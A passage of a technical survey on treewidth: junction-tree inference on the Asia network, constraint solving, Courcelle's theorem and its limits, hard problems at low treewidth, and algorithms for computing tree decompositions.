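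Some questions restrict the order in which we can eliminate variables. To find the most probable combination of the thirty symptoms, whether or not the patient has the disease, we must sum over the disease and then maximise over the symptoms. We cannot swap these operations. If one combination has the values 5 with the disease and 5 without it, and another has 9 and 0, the larger of the two sums is 10, but the sum of the two maxima is 9 + 5 = 14. Dechter therefore eliminates the variables to be maximised last. On the star, this forces us to remove the disease first and build the billion-entry table. If we instead ask for the most probable values of all 31 variables together, every step is a maximum, so we can eliminate the variables in any order.

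### The Asia network

Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, introduced a fictitious chest clinic that has become a standard example. Højsgaard (2012), in *Graphical Independence Networks with the gRain Package for R*, reproduces its probabilities. It has eight yes/no variables:

- One patient in a hundred has recently visited Asia.
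- Tuberculosis has probability 5% after such a visit and 1% otherwise.
- Half of the patients smoke.
- Lung cancer has probability 10% in smokers and 1% in others.
- Bronchitis has probability 60% in smokers and 30% in others.
- The variable "either" is yes exactly if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer.
- The X-ray is positive with probability 98% if "either" is yes and 5% if it is no.
- Dyspnoea, or shortness of breath, has probability 90% if the patient has bronchitis and "either" is yes, 80% with bronchitis alone, 70% with "either" alone and 10% with neither.

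Tuberculosis and lung cancer are both parents of "either", so the moral graph joins them. It also joins "either" to bronchitis, since both are parents of dyspnoea. The graph is still not chordal, because smoking, lung cancer, "either" and bronchitis form a cycle of four with no diagonal. An edge between lung cancer and bronchitis repairs this. (An edge between smoking and "either" would do as well.) The graph now has six maximal cliques, which serve as the bags of a tree decomposition:

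| Clique | Entries | Attached to the clique of | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| lung cancer, either, bronchitis | 8 | none (root) | none |
| tuberculosis, lung cancer, either | 8 | the root | lung cancer, either |
| smoking, lung cancer, bronchitis | 8 | the root | lung cancer, bronchitis |
| dyspnoea, either, bronchitis | 8 | the root | either, bronchitis |
| Asia, tuberculosis | 4 | tuberculosis and lung cancer | tuberculosis |
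| X-ray, either | 4 | dyspnoea | either |

Without Asia and the X-ray, this is the six-vertex graph again, with a central triangle and three other triangles around it. The treewidth is 2. The six tables have 40 entries in total and none has more than 8, whereas the joint table of all eight variables has 2^8 = 256 entries.

Suppose a patient has recently visited Asia and has dyspnoea, and we want to know the probability of lung cancer. We keep only the entries with Asia = yes and dyspnoea = yes, and send messages towards the root.

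Given the visit to Asia, the probability of tuberculosis is 0.05. If the patient has lung cancer, "either" is certainly yes. Otherwise, it is yes with probability 0.05 and no with probability 0.95. These numbers form the message from the tuberculosis clique.

The message from the smoking clique gives the probability of each combination of lung cancer and bronchitis. The probability of having both diseases is 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.6 for smokers plus 0.5 · 0.01 · 0.3 for others, or 0.0315. The message from the dyspnoea clique consists of the four probabilities of dyspnoea listed above. The X-ray clique contributes only factors of 1, because no X-ray result has been observed and the probabilities of the two possible results add up to 1.

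The root multiplies the three messages. Two of its eight entries are zero, because lung cancer rules out "either" = no. The other six are:

| Lung cancer | Either | Bronchitis | From tuberculosis | From smoking | From dyspnoea | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0.0315 | 0.9 | 0.0284 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 0.0235 | 0.7 | 0.0165 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.05 | 0.4185 | 0.9 | 0.0188 |
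| no | yes | no | 0.05 | 0.5265 | 0.7 | 0.0184 |
| no | no | yes | 0.95 | 0.4185 | 0.8 | 0.3181 |
| no | no | no | 0.95 | 0.5265 | 0.1 | 0.0500 |

The products add up to 0.4501, which is the probability of dyspnoea in a patient who has visited Asia. The two rows with lung cancer add up to 0.0448, so the probability of lung cancer is 0.0448 / 0.4501, or about 10%, up from 5.5% before the two findings. The same table gives 81% for bronchitis, up from 45%.

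The reduction in work is modest on such a small network. For a similar query with four findings, *Junction Trees and Message Passing* counts 240 arithmetic operations when the sums are arranged well and 1,504 when they are not. But with the good arrangement, the number of operations grows in proportion to the number of variables if the width stays fixed, while the joint table doubles in size with each added yes/no variable. Højsgaard reports that the same software has been applied successfully to a genetics network with 80,000 variables.

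### Answering every query in two passes

Each run of elimination answers one question. If the doctor now asks about tuberculosis, the algorithm has to start again with an order that ends in a different variable. The course notes *Junction tree algorithm* point out that this is wasteful, since the second run mostly recomputes tables that the first already produced.

The remedy is to keep the tree of cliques, known as a junction tree, and store the messages. The message across an edge depends only on the tables behind it, not on the question, and each edge needs one message in each direction. The algorithm first collects messages from the leaves to the root, then distributes them from the root back to the leaves. The junction tree for the Asia network has five edges, so this takes ten messages. The algorithm then multiplies each clique's table by all the messages that clique has received, and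 the result takes the whole network into account. To get the probability of a single variable, one picks a clique that contains it and sums out the clique's other variables.

When a clique sends a message to a neighbour, it must leave out the message it received from that neighbour, or the same evidence would be counted twice. In the example, the root's message to the tuberculosis clique is computed by multiplying only the messages from smoking and dyspnoea and summing over bronchitis. For "either" = yes, its entries are 0.0448 with lung cancer and 0.7452 without. Tuberculosis makes "either" certain and had probability 0.05, so the new total for tuberculosis is 0.05 · (0.0448 + 0.7452) = 0.0395. Dividing by 0.4501 gives a probability of about 8.8%.

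Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter get the same effect by division. Their algorithm updates the clique tables themselves. When a clique sends its message towards the root, it divides its own table by that message. When messages come back from the root, the clique can multiply its table by the neighbour's full message without counting anything twice. At the end, every clique table holds the exact joint probabilities of its variables. The probability of a complete assignment is the product of the clique entries divided by the product of the separator entries.

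After a further finding, only one more outward pass is needed, starting from a clique that contains the new variable. If the X-ray is positive, Højsgaard gets 44% for lung cancer and 39% for tuberculosis. The probability of bronchitis drops from 81% to 63%, because the other two diseases have become more likely explanations of the dyspnoea. The Asia clique is two steps from the nearest clique that contains bronchitis, yet each step involved at most three variables. Shafer and Shenoy (1990), in *Probability Propagation*, call this local computation and trace the basic algorithm back through several earlier papers, including one by Pearl on trees.

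The two passes do not directly give joint probabilities of variables that never share a clique, such as lung cancer, bronchitis and tuberculosis. Højsgaard found that 200 queries for their joint probabilities took 4.7 seconds on the ordinary junction tree. Forcing the three variables into one clique cut the time to 0.03 seconds but increased the largest table from 8 entries to 16.

### Searching without backtracking

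Constraint solvers usually search by giving variables values one at a time, and they backtrack to change an earlier choice when some variable has no value left. In 1982, Eugene Freuder asked when such a search never needs to backtrack. Dechter and Pearl report his answer, which relates the order of the search to how much the constraints have already been worked out.

Freuder's width of an order is the largest number of earlier neighbours that any variable has. Unlike the width of an elimination order, it ignores edges that elimination would add. A problem is i-consistent if every consistent choice of values for i − 1 variables can be extended to any further variable, and strongly i-consistent if it is also j-consistent for every j < i. Freuder showed that a search along an order of width w never backtracks if the problem is strongly (w + 1)-consistent. When the search reaches a variable,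 at most w earlier variables constrain it, so strong consistency guarantees that it has a value compatible with theirs.

A tree has width 1, since each vertex can come after its parent. It therefore needs only 2-consistency, which we can establish by deleting every value that has no compatible value at some neighbour. Solving the whole problem this way takes about n · d² steps.

Establishing higher levels of consistency can create new constraints between variables that had none, and these may raise the width. In a square grid taken row by row, every vertex has at most two earlier neighbours, the one above and the one to the left. Freuder's width is therefore 2 for a grid of any size, although the treewidth equals the number of rows. This low width helps little, because making the problem 3-consistent can add edges that raise the width above 2.

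Dechter and Pearl's method, adaptive consistency, does not fix the level of consistency in advance. It processes the variables from last to first. For each variable, it records which combinations of values for the earlier neighbours leave that variable at least one allowed value, then adds edges between those neighbours. This is variable elimination with "and" and "or" as the operations. The search then assigns values to the variables from first to last.

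Their example has five variables, A to E, with constraints on the pairs AC, AD, BD, CE and DE. Suppose each variable can be 1, 2 or 3, A must equal C, and the other four pairs must differ. A search in the order E, D, C, A, B might choose E = 1, D = 2 and C = 2, which breaks no constraint. But then A must be 2 to equal C and must not be 2 because of D, so the search has to backtrack. Eliminating A before the search adds the constraint that C and D must differ. The search then chooses C = 3, A = 3 and B = 1 without backtracking.

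The other method in the paper, tree clustering, is the constraint version of the junction tree. It works as follows:

1. Add edges to the constraint graph until it is chordal.
2. Find its maximal cliques.
3. Connect them in a tree.
4. List all the solutions within each clique.
5. Treat each clique as a single variable, with these solutions as its values, and solve the resulting tree.

In the example, the cliques are {A,C,D}, {C,D,E} and {B,D}. The clique {C,D,E} has 12 solutions alone, but only the 6 in which C and D differ are consistent with solutions of {A,C,D}. Adaptive consistency never lists the other 6, because it has already applied the constraint from A to C and D. Dechter and Pearl therefore prefer adaptive consistency for finding one solution, and tree clustering for building a database to answer many different queries. The worst-case running time of both methods is exponential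 in the size of the largest clique.

Tree clustering and the algorithm of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter appeared in the same year and use nearly the same steps for different purposes. In *Unifying Cluster-Tree Decompositions for Reasoning in Graphical Models*, Kask, Dechter and colleagues (2005) later described them as members of one family and extended bucket elimination to trees.

### When the tables are too large

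Observations make elimination easier. Once we know a variable's value, we keep only the matching entries in every table that mentions it, and those tables no longer depend on it. We can then remove the variable from the graph without joining its neighbours. Dechter therefore processes observed variables first.

Another method, called conditioning, is to fix a variable, run the elimination once for each of its possible values, and combine the results. In the Asia network, fixing "either" leaves a path from Asia through tuberculosis, lung cancer, smoking and bronchitis to dyspnoea, with the X-ray on its own. Two runs with tables of at most four entries then replace one run with tables of eight entries.

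Conditioning on c variables takes d^c runs. If the rest of the graph has treewidth w, the time is about n · d^(c+w+1), but the memory is only about n · d^w. Conditioning saves memory but never improves the bound on time, because adding the c variables to every bag of a decomposition of the rest gives a decomposition of the whole graph, whose treewidth is therefore at most c + w. Conditioning on every variable is exhaustive search, which needs hardly any memory. Dechter and El Fattah (2001) combine the two methods, with a single parameter that sets how much memory to exchange for time.

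When neither time nor memory is sufficient, one has to give up exact answers, as *A scheme for approximating probabilistic inference* (2013) does for networks of large width. How often this happens in practice was already in dispute when Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter presented their paper to the Royal Statistical Society. In the *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* (1988), David Hand doubted that large sparse networks suit every problem, and thought many would be better described by broad, shallow networks in which each variable has many parents. Such networks are bad for elimination because a yes/no variable with twenty yes/no parents has a table over 21 variables, with about two million entries, before elimination starts.

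Frank Kelly observed in the same discussion that the moral graph can contain more edges than necessary. If the table for dyspnoea were a product of one table over dyspnoea and "either" and another over dyspnoea and bronchitis, "either" and bronchitis would not need an edge between them. So the width an algorithm must handle depends partly on how finely someone splits the tables before drawing the graph.

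## Which problems small treewidth makes easy, and which it does not

Independent set, dominating set and Hamiltonian cycle each needed its own table and its own argument that the table recorded enough. In 1990, Bruno Courcelle proved a theorem that covers all three and many other problems. By this theorem, if a graph property can be written as a formula φ in monadic second-order logic (MSO), there is an algorithm that decides it in time f(φ,k) · n on graphs with n vertices and treewidth k. This time is linear in n when φ and k are fixed.

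### A language for graph properties

MSO has variables for vertices and variables for sets of vertices. Its basic statements are that two vertices are neighbours, or that a vertex belongs to a set. One can combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and put quantifiers in front: ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for all". The following formula expresses that a graph is 3-colourable:

∃R ∃G ∃B [ ∀v (v ∈ R or v ∈ G or v ∈ B) and ∀u ∀v (if u and v are neighbours, then none of R, G and B contains both) ]

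In words, there are three sets that together cover all the vertices, and no two neighbours share a set. (A vertex that lies in two of the sets can take either colour.)

MSO without set variables is first-order logic, which can express that a graph has four vertices of which no two are neighbours, but not that the graph is 3-colourable or connected. Courcelle's theorem also holds for a stronger language with variables for sets of edges, which is needed to express that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. The formula states that some set of edges has exactly two edges at every vertex and, for every division of the vertices into two non-empty groups, contains an edge joining the groups. Other extensions of the theorem cover finding the largest or minimum-weight set that satisfies a formula, or testing whether the size of a set is even. But no MSO formula can express that two arbitrary sets have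 the same size.

### Boundary classes

In the proof, we consider a part of the graph that touches the rest only at a boundary, such as the vertices of one bag. A completion is any graph that we can glue on along this boundary. Two parts with the same boundary are equivalent if, for every completion, either both of the resulting graphs have the property or neither does.

In the six-vertex example, one part is the triangle a, b, c with boundary b, c. For 3-colourability, this triangle is equivalent to a single edge between b and c, since both allow exactly the boundary colourings in which b and c differ. They are not equivalent for Hamiltonian cycles. Suppose the completion adds two vertices x and y, each adjacent to b and c. The edge then becomes a graph with the Hamiltonian cycle b, x, c, y. The triangle becomes a graph with no Hamiltonian cycle, because a, x and y would each need an edge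 to b, and a cycle uses only two edges at b.

For 3-colourability, the class of a part depends only on which colourings of its boundary extend to the whole part. Three boundary vertices have 27 colourings, but the colours are interchangeable, so only the pattern matters. There are five patterns: all three vertices have the same colour, all three differ, or exactly one of the three pairs matches. Some subset of these patterns extends to the whole part, so there are at most 2^5 = 32 classes, however large the part is.

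Every MSO formula likewise has finitely many classes for a boundary of fixed size. *Courcelle's Theorem* (2024) gives a self-contained proof, based on the relevant sentences having only finitely many different meanings. We can also see this by removing the quantifiers one at a time, treating a single vertex as a set with one element. Once we have chosen all the sets, the formula can test only finitely many facts about them, so the parts fall into finitely many types. If there are N types when we have chosen all but the last few sets, then there are at most 2^N types one choice earlier, because a part's type is then the collection of types it can reach through the different choices of that set. A set in the glued graph is a set in each part, with the two agreeing on the boundary, so the types of the parts determine the type of the whole.

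A finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states, can now move up the tree decomposition using the classes as its states. At each node it looks up the new class from the classes of the node's children, and the class at the root gives the answer. These lookups are well defined because equivalent parts stay equivalent when the same step extends both. If some completion distinguished the extended parts, then the step followed by that completion would distinguish the original parts. The lookup tables depend on φ and k but not on n, so the work at each node takes constant time.

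According to *Myhill-Nerode methods for hypergraphs* (2012), a finite tree automaton can decide a property of graphs built with a bounded boundary exactly when the property has finitely many classes. *MSOL-Definability Equals Recognizability for Halin Graphs and Bounded Degree k-Outerplanar Graphs* (2015) showed that, for some special families of graphs, MSO can express every property such an automaton can decide. Mikołaj Bojańczyk and Michał Pilipczuk later proved this for all graphs of bounded treewidth, provided the logic can also count modulo a fixed number.

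So the number of boundary classes decides whether a problem splits at a given boundary. If a part sends a single message upwards, inequivalent parts must send different messages, since some completion requires different answers for them. With C classes, the message needs about log₂ C bits in the worst case, and that many bits are always enough. Whether a graph has an even number of vertices depends on every vertex, yet it has two classes and needs one bit. Whether a graph has as many red vertices as blue ones has a class for every possible difference. No finite automaton can decide it, but a message of about log n bits suffices. At the other extreme, almost every part is in a class of its own, and the message has to be as long as a description of the part. Small treewidth guarantees only that the boundaries are small. The property must guarantee that a small boundary has few classes. (Even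 then, working out which class a part belongs to can be hard.)

### The price of generality

The step from N types to 2^N also causes the theorem's main weakness. Starting from N = 3, the bound grows to 8, then 256, then about 10^77. We can choose several sets in one step if their quantifiers are of the same kind, but each alternation between ∃ and ∀ adds another exponential. This makes f a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the formula. No tower of fixed height bounds f, so f is called non-elementary.

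If P ≠ NP, a better proof would not remove the tower. *The complexity of first-order and monadic second-order logic revisited* (Frick and Grohe, 2002) showed that, under this assumption, no algorithm decides MSO properties of strings in time f(φ) times a polynomial in the string's length, where f is elementary. It proved the same for first-order logic under a stronger assumption. *Model Checking Lower Bounds for Simple Graphs* (Lampis, 2013) extended the MSO result to unlabelled paths, assuming that E and NE, two classes of exponential-time problems, differ.

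These results concern the worst formulas, and most of the problems in the previous sections need few alternations. In *Fine-Grained Bounds for Courcelle's Theorem*, Lokshtanov, Panolan and colleagues (2026) worked out how each kind of quantifier contributes to the running time. For a fixed formula whose quantifiers form d blocks, each of one kind, the time grows with the treewidth as a tower of height d − 1. The formula for 3-colourability has two blocks, so the general algorithm takes 2 to a power polynomial in k, which is worse than the 3^k of the hand-made table but not a tower. They also proved nearly matching lower bounds, but these assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted ETH, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recount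 in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The refutation does not affect the algorithm or Frick and Grohe's result for MSO, which needs only P ≠ NP.

Lampis (2026) proved in *First Order Logic on Pathwidth Revisited Again* that on graphs of bounded pathwidth, the time to decide a first-order property is elementary in the formula, rather than a tower of exponentials that grows with it. Under standard assumptions, no such bound holds for first-order logic on trees or for MSO on graphs of pathwidth 1, so the restrictions to first-order logic and to bounded pathwidth are both needed. This is a rare case in which pathwidth and treewidth lead to very different running times.

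The proof uses two limits of first-order logic. The first is that a formula with q quantifiers cannot count past q, so if a graph contains q + 1 identical parts, we can delete one without changing whether the formula holds. The leaves of a star are identical, but a long path has no identical parts to delete. The second limit is that whether the formula holds depends only on what the graph looks like within a distance of roughly 2^q of each vertex, so a very long path is indistinguishable from a shorter path plus a separate cycle. Lampis finds places in a long path decomposition that look alike, and shows that one could cut and rejoin the graph there to produce q + 1 identical rings. The algorithm removes the vertices of one ring and leaves the rest of the graph in its original arrangement. It repeats this until no vertex has too many neighbours, then applies an older algorithm for such graphs.

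The saving is theoretical, because the running time is now a tower of exponentials whose height is roughly 16 times the pathwidth, and some tower of this kind is unavoidable. The same trick fails for MSO because MSO can express connectedness, which distinguishes a single path from a path plus a separate cycle.

### List colouring: too many values

In list colouring, each vertex has its own list of allowed colours, and neighbours must still get different colours. The total number of colours can grow with the graph, so a fixed formula with one set per colour cannot express the problem. The table has to record the exact colour of each boundary vertex, which takes up to d^(k+1) entries when there are d colours in total. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k.

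That seems unavoidable, because list colouring is W[1]-hard when the parameter is treewidth. Szeider (2011) gives a short proof in *Not So Easy Problems for Tree Decomposable Graphs*. It starts with a graph whose vertices are divided into k groups and the problem of finding a clique with one vertex from each group, which is as hard as finding cliques in general. The proof constructs a new graph with one hub per group, whose list of colours is the vertices in that group. For every two non-adjacent vertices u and v from different groups, the new graph also has a vertex adjacent to both groups' hubs, with the list {u, v}. If the hubs are coloured u and v, this vertex has no colour left. Otherwise it has at least one. A valid colouring therefore exists exactly when the original graph has a clique with one vertex from each group.

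Removing the k hubs leaves no edges at all, so the treewidth is at most k. As *List Colouring Trees in Logarithmic Space* (2022) remarks, the problem is thus hard even when a small set of vertices touches every edge. An algorithm that was fixed-parameter tractable in treewidth would contradict FPT ≠ W[1]. Szeider cited ETH in support of that assumption, since FPT = W[1] would refute ETH, and this support is now gone. But Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still treats FPT ≠ W[1] as the standard assumption of the field. (List colouring is also complete for a class defined by small-memory computation, which has its own section below.)

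Equitable colouring, which asks for a colouring with r colours in which the numbers of vertices of each colour differ by at most one, has a related difficulty. Besides the colours on the boundary, the message must record how many vertices of each colour the part contains, and these counts can take around n^r values. Szeider reports that the problem is W[1]-hard even when treewidth and r are both parameters.

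### Steiner forest: unfinished connections

Cut and Count solves the Steiner tree problem, in which all the given vertices must be connected, in single-exponential time. In the Steiner forest problem, the input is instead a list of pairs of vertices, and the goal is a minimum-weight set of edges that connects each pair, though different pairs may be in different pieces. Elisabeth Gassner proved that this problem is NP-hard even at treewidth 3, and Bateni, Hajiaghayi and Marx proved it independently in *Approximation Schemes for Steiner Forest on Planar Graphs* (2009).

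Suppose a part contains one vertex from each of 20 pairs, all the partners lie outside it, and its boundary has three vertices. For each of the 20 vertices, the message must record which boundary vertex it is connected to, because its partner has to reach the same piece. This gives up to 3^20 combinations, about 3.5 billion, and the number grows exponentially with the number of unfinished pairs even though the boundary stays the same size. In the Steiner tree problem, all the vertices that must be connected end up in one piece, so the message does not need to record which boundary vertex each one is connected to.

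*Steiner Forest for H-Subgraph-Free Graphs* (2026) proves that Steiner Forest is NP-complete even on graphs where removing some set of three vertices leaves only pieces of at most two vertices. Treewidth does not account for the list of pairs to be connected, which is part of the input but not part of the graph. If the treewidth is still bounded after adding an edge for every pair, the version of Courcelle's theorem for minimum-weight edge sets gives a linear-time algorithm.

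An efficient algorithm sometimes exists even when the number of combinations is large. At treewidth 2, a part has two exits, and the cost depends on which of its unfinished vertices lead to which exit. With 20 unfinished vertices, there are about a million combinations. Bateni and colleagues showed that these costs are always the costs of cutting a certain directed graph in two. The algorithm passes this graph up instead of the table and runs in polynomial time. At treewidth 3, the costs no longer have this form. For any fixed treewidth, however, a polynomial-time algorithm can still get within any chosen percentage of the optimum by keeping only a well-chosen selection of the combinations.

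### Bandwidth: competition for places

The bandwidth problem is to number the vertices from 1 to n so that the ends of every edge have numbers at most b apart. It comes from work with large matrices, where calculations are faster if the non-zero entries lie close to the diagonal. Dregi and Lokshtanov (2014), in *Parameterized Complexity of Bandwidth on Trees*, note that the problem is NP-complete even on caterpillars with hairs of length at most 3, which are trees made of a central path with short paths, the hairs, hanging from it. Even approximating the bandwidth of a caterpillar within a constant factor is NP-hard, according to *Forbidden Subgraphs of Graphs with Low Bandwidth* (2026).

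A caterpillar has treewidth 1, and removing one vertex of the central path separates the two sides. But no number can be used on both sides. If each side has 20 vertices, there are about 138 billion ways to divide 40 numbers between them, and the message from one side would have to record which of these divisions work for that side.

Dregi and Lokshtanov use this competition to encode the search for a k-vertex clique in a graph as a bandwidth problem on a tree of pathwidth at most 2. They attach k long paths to one vertex and design the rest of the tree so that all k must run side by side through the same stretch of numbers. Each path carries a large star that fits only into one of n gaps, and the gap it occupies determines which vertex is chosen for the clique. Further along, the paths carry extra leaves that fit only if the chosen vertices are neighbours. Bandwidth is therefore W[1]-hard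 on such trees with b as the parameter. The k paths are separate once their common vertex is removed, and they constrain one another only by taking up room.

If we write bandwidth as a constraint problem with one variable for each vertex's number, every two variables must differ. The constraint graph is therefore complete and has treewidth n − 1, even when the input graph is a tree.

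## Finding a good decomposition, and the widths of real problems

All the methods described so far require first finding a tree decomposition or an elimination order. A group of agents faces the same task when it decides who will work on which part. In 1987 Stefan Arnborg, Derek Corneil and Andrzej Proskurowski proved that computing treewidth is NP-hard. Bonnet (2024) reports in *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* that it remains NP-hard when every vertex has exactly three neighbours. But a decomposition is mainly useful when its width k is small, so an algorithm for finding one can be acceptable even if it takes time exponential in k. A decomposition somewhat wider than the best one also gives correct answers, but more slowly.

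### Building a decomposition from separators

Bodlaender describes a recursive procedure that many algorithms share. Its input is a graph, a target width k and a set X of vertices that must all lie in the root bag. X is empty at the start. With one standard choice of sizes, the steps are:

1. If the graph has at most 4k + 5 vertices, put them all in one bag and stop.
2. Otherwise, add vertices to X until it has 3k + 4.
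3. Find a set S of at most k + 1 vertices whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than 2k + 2 vertices of X. If there is no such set, the treewidth is greater than k.
4. Create a bag containing X and S.
5. Run the procedure on each piece together with S. The new X consists of S and the vertices of the old X that lie in the piece. Attach the root bag of the result to the bag from step 4.

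If the treewidth is at most k, step 3 always succeeds, because some bag of the best decomposition splits the graph into pieces that each contain at most half of X. The result is a valid decomposition because the new X contains every vertex that a piece's graph shares with the bag above it. Each piece together with S contains at most 3k + 3 of the 3k + 4 vertices of X, so the graph gets smaller every time and the recursion ends. No bag has more than 4k + 5 vertices, so the width is at most 4k + 4, about four times the target.

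The algorithm can find S by trying every way of dividing X into vertices on the left, vertices on the right and vertices to remove. For each division, a standard network-flow calculation finds the smallest set that separates left from right. There are at most 3^(3k+4) divisions, which is 59,049 for k = 2 but more than 10^16 for k = 10.

Uriel Feige, MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi and James Lee avoided this exponential search by using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to find separators that are nearly as small as possible. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for every k and produces a decomposition whose width is at most about √(log k) times the treewidth. Bonnet lists this as the best guarantee known for a polynomial-time algorithm.

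### Algorithms that are fast when the width is small

Very small widths have their own tests. A graph has treewidth at most 1 exactly when it has no cycles, and at most 3 exactly when a set of six reduction rules can shrink it to the empty graph. Bodlaender reports that these tests run very fast in practice.

In the 1990s, Bodlaender found an algorithm that, for any fixed k, either finds a tree decomposition of width k or shows that none exists. It takes time 2^O(k³) · n, which is linear in the number of vertices n. It first shrinks the graph, usually by merging pairs of neighbouring vertices, and finds a decomposition of the smaller graph by recursion. Undoing the mergers at most doubles the size of each bag, so the original graph now has a decomposition of width at most 2k + 1. Dynamic programming over that decomposition then gives the final answer. Each round removes a fixed fraction of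 the vertices, so the total time stays linear. The constant factor is so large that Bodlaender calls the algorithm useless in practice. In Hein Röhrig's experiments, it took too long even for k = 4.

Tuukka Korhonen's 2021 algorithm finds a decomposition of width at most 2k + 1, or reports that the treewidth is greater than k, in time 2^O(k) · n. It starts with a decomposition that is too wide and repairs it. As long as the largest bag has more than 2k + 2 vertices, a graph of treewidth k has a small separator that divides this bag into smaller parts. The algorithm cuts the whole decomposition along the separator and joins the pieces at a new bag. It chooses the separators so that the total number of changes is linear in n.

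Korhonen and Daniel Lokshtanov extended this kind of repair to computing treewidth exactly in 2023. Their algorithm replaces a largest bag with a tree of smaller bags, and repeats this until no further improvement is possible. It takes time 2^O(k²) · n^4, which grows more slowly with k than the running time of Bodlaender's algorithm but faster with n. A variant that allows a width up to (1 + ε) times the optimum takes time 2^O(k log k / ε) · n^4.

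In all these running times, the function of k multiplies the size of the graph. Korhonen, Lokshtanov and Saurabh (2026), in *Courcelle's Theorem in Truly Linear FPT*, showed that the two can be added instead. They compute the exact treewidth of a graph with n vertices and m edges in time O(n + m) + f(k). If the graph is large enough compared with f(k), this takes little longer than reading the input. Their method includes an approximation algorithm that takes time O(n + m) whatever the treewidth, but its decompositions can be wider than optimal by a factor exponential in k.

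If k is not small, the fastest exact algorithm in Bonnet's list takes time O(1.7347^n).

### How well a fast algorithm can approximate

Between the factor of √(log k) and an exact answer, there is room for much better approximations. Until Bonnet's paper, nobody could exclude a polynomial-time algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the treewidth, assuming only P ≠ NP. Bonnet proved that getting within a factor of 1.00005 is already NP-hard. (A stronger conjecture, about how hard it is to find sets of vertices with few edges leaving them, rules out every constant factor.)

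The proof turns a formula with three literals per clause into a graph made of three large cliques. For each variable, the second clique has a group of vertices that stands for "true", the third has a group that stands for "false", and every vertex in one group is adjacent to every vertex in the other. For each clause, the first clique has seven vertices, one for each combination of values for its three variables that satisfies it. Each such vertex is adjacent to the groups for its three values.

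Every clique fits into a single bag, so there is a best decomposition with three branches that meet at a central bag, each ending in a bag that contains one of the cliques. If an edge runs between two cliques, the central bag must contain at least one of its ends, because otherwise the two ends would be confined to different branches. For every variable, the central bag must therefore contain the whole "true" group or the whole "false" group, which sets the variable's value. The groups are large enough that including both never helps. A clause vertex can stay out of the central bag only if the bag contains all three groups adjacent to it. If the chosen values satisfy the clause, exactly one of its seven vertices can stay out. The bag therefore gets smaller by one vertex for each satisfied clause. We could use a very accurate estimate of the treewidth to work out roughly how many clauses can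 be satisfied together, and estimating that number accurately is already NP-hard.

Bonnet's other two results assumed ETH, so its refutation leaves them unproven. They were that computing treewidth exactly takes time exponential in n, and that approximating it within some constant factor takes almost as long. However, the refutation does not immediately give a faster algorithm for treewidth. The new algorithms for 3-SAT speed up another problem only if a formula with few variables can express it, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that about n log n variables are already too many. The usual formula for treewidth, which Krone (2026) also uses in *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings*, has a variable for every pair of vertices, to express which comes first in the elimination order.

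### Choosing an elimination order greedily

Most programs build an elimination order one vertex at a time with a simple rule. The min-fill heuristic removes a vertex whose removal adds the fewest edges, while min-degree removes a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours.

Take the 3 × 3 grid with rows a b c, d e f and g h i. Removing a corner adds one edge, removing the middle vertex of a side adds three, and removing the centre e adds six. Min-fill therefore starts with a corner, and if we prefer corners whenever there is a tie, it continues like this:

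| Removed vertex | Remaining neighbours | Edges added |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, d | bd |
| c | b, f | bf |
| g | d, h | dh |
| i | f, h | fh |
| b | d, e, f | df |
| d | e, f, h | none |

The last three vertices are neighbours of one another, so removing them adds no edges. No vertex had more than three neighbours when it was removed, so the order has width 3, which is the treewidth of this grid.

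A similar procedure gives a lower bound by repeatedly merging a vertex with the fewest neighbours into one of those neighbours. Merging a corner of the grid into a neighbour has the same effect as removing the corner and joining its two neighbours. After all four corners are gone, b, d, e, f and h remain, each with at least three neighbours. Every graph of treewidth k has a vertex with at most k neighbours, so this smaller graph has treewidth at least 3. Merging never raises the treewidth, so the grid also has treewidth at least 3.

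The two bounds are often far apart on larger graphs. Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data*, applied such heuristics to 25 graphs, allowing at least two weeks for each. Min-fill usually gave the narrowest decompositions. Min-degree was nearly as good and was the only one that finished on some large graphs. The lower bounds were much weaker. For three road networks with over a million vertices each, the best lower bound was 5, while the narrowest decompositions found had widths between 189 and 333.

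Separators work better than either greedy rule on road networks. *Graph Bisection with Pareto-Optimization* (2015) uses nested dissection, which finds a small separator that splits the graph into two large parts, places the separator's vertices last in the elimination order, and repeats this on each part. The paper introduces FlowCutter, a program that finds the separators by computing flows between randomly chosen pairs of vertices.

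Proving that a width is optimal requires an exact solver. Krone first computes the greedy upper bound and the lower bound from merging. If they differ, it splits the graph along separators that are certain not to affect the treewidth, and passes what is left to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a logical formula. One benchmark graph with 87 vertices had bounds of 10 and 13. The solver took about 39 seconds to prove that the treewidth was 13, so the greedy order was already optimal. The solver spends most of its time on widths close to the true value, where it is hardest to prove that no narrower decomposition exists.

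Krone also tested the program on 100 graphs of 48 to 3,706 vertices from PACE 2017, a programming competition. With a limit of five minutes per graph, it solved only those for which the two bounds already agreed. The two best programs from the competition, which use methods designed specifically for treewidth, solved most of the graphs on the same computer. *Computing Tree Decompositions with FlowCutter* (2017) recommends Hisao Tamaki's program, which won the competition, for small graphs when the smallest width matters most, and FlowCutter for large graphs or when a nearly optimal width is enough.

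### Programs, molecules and queries

Some graphs need no search for a decomposition because the way people wrote them down provides one. The control-flow graph of a program has a vertex for each statement and an edge to each statement that can come next. Mikkel Thorup proved in 1998 that these graphs have small treewidth if the program contains no goto statements. Nested conditions and loops alone give treewidth at most 2. Each other type of construct, such as leaving a loop early, raises the bound by at most 1, no matter how often the program uses it.

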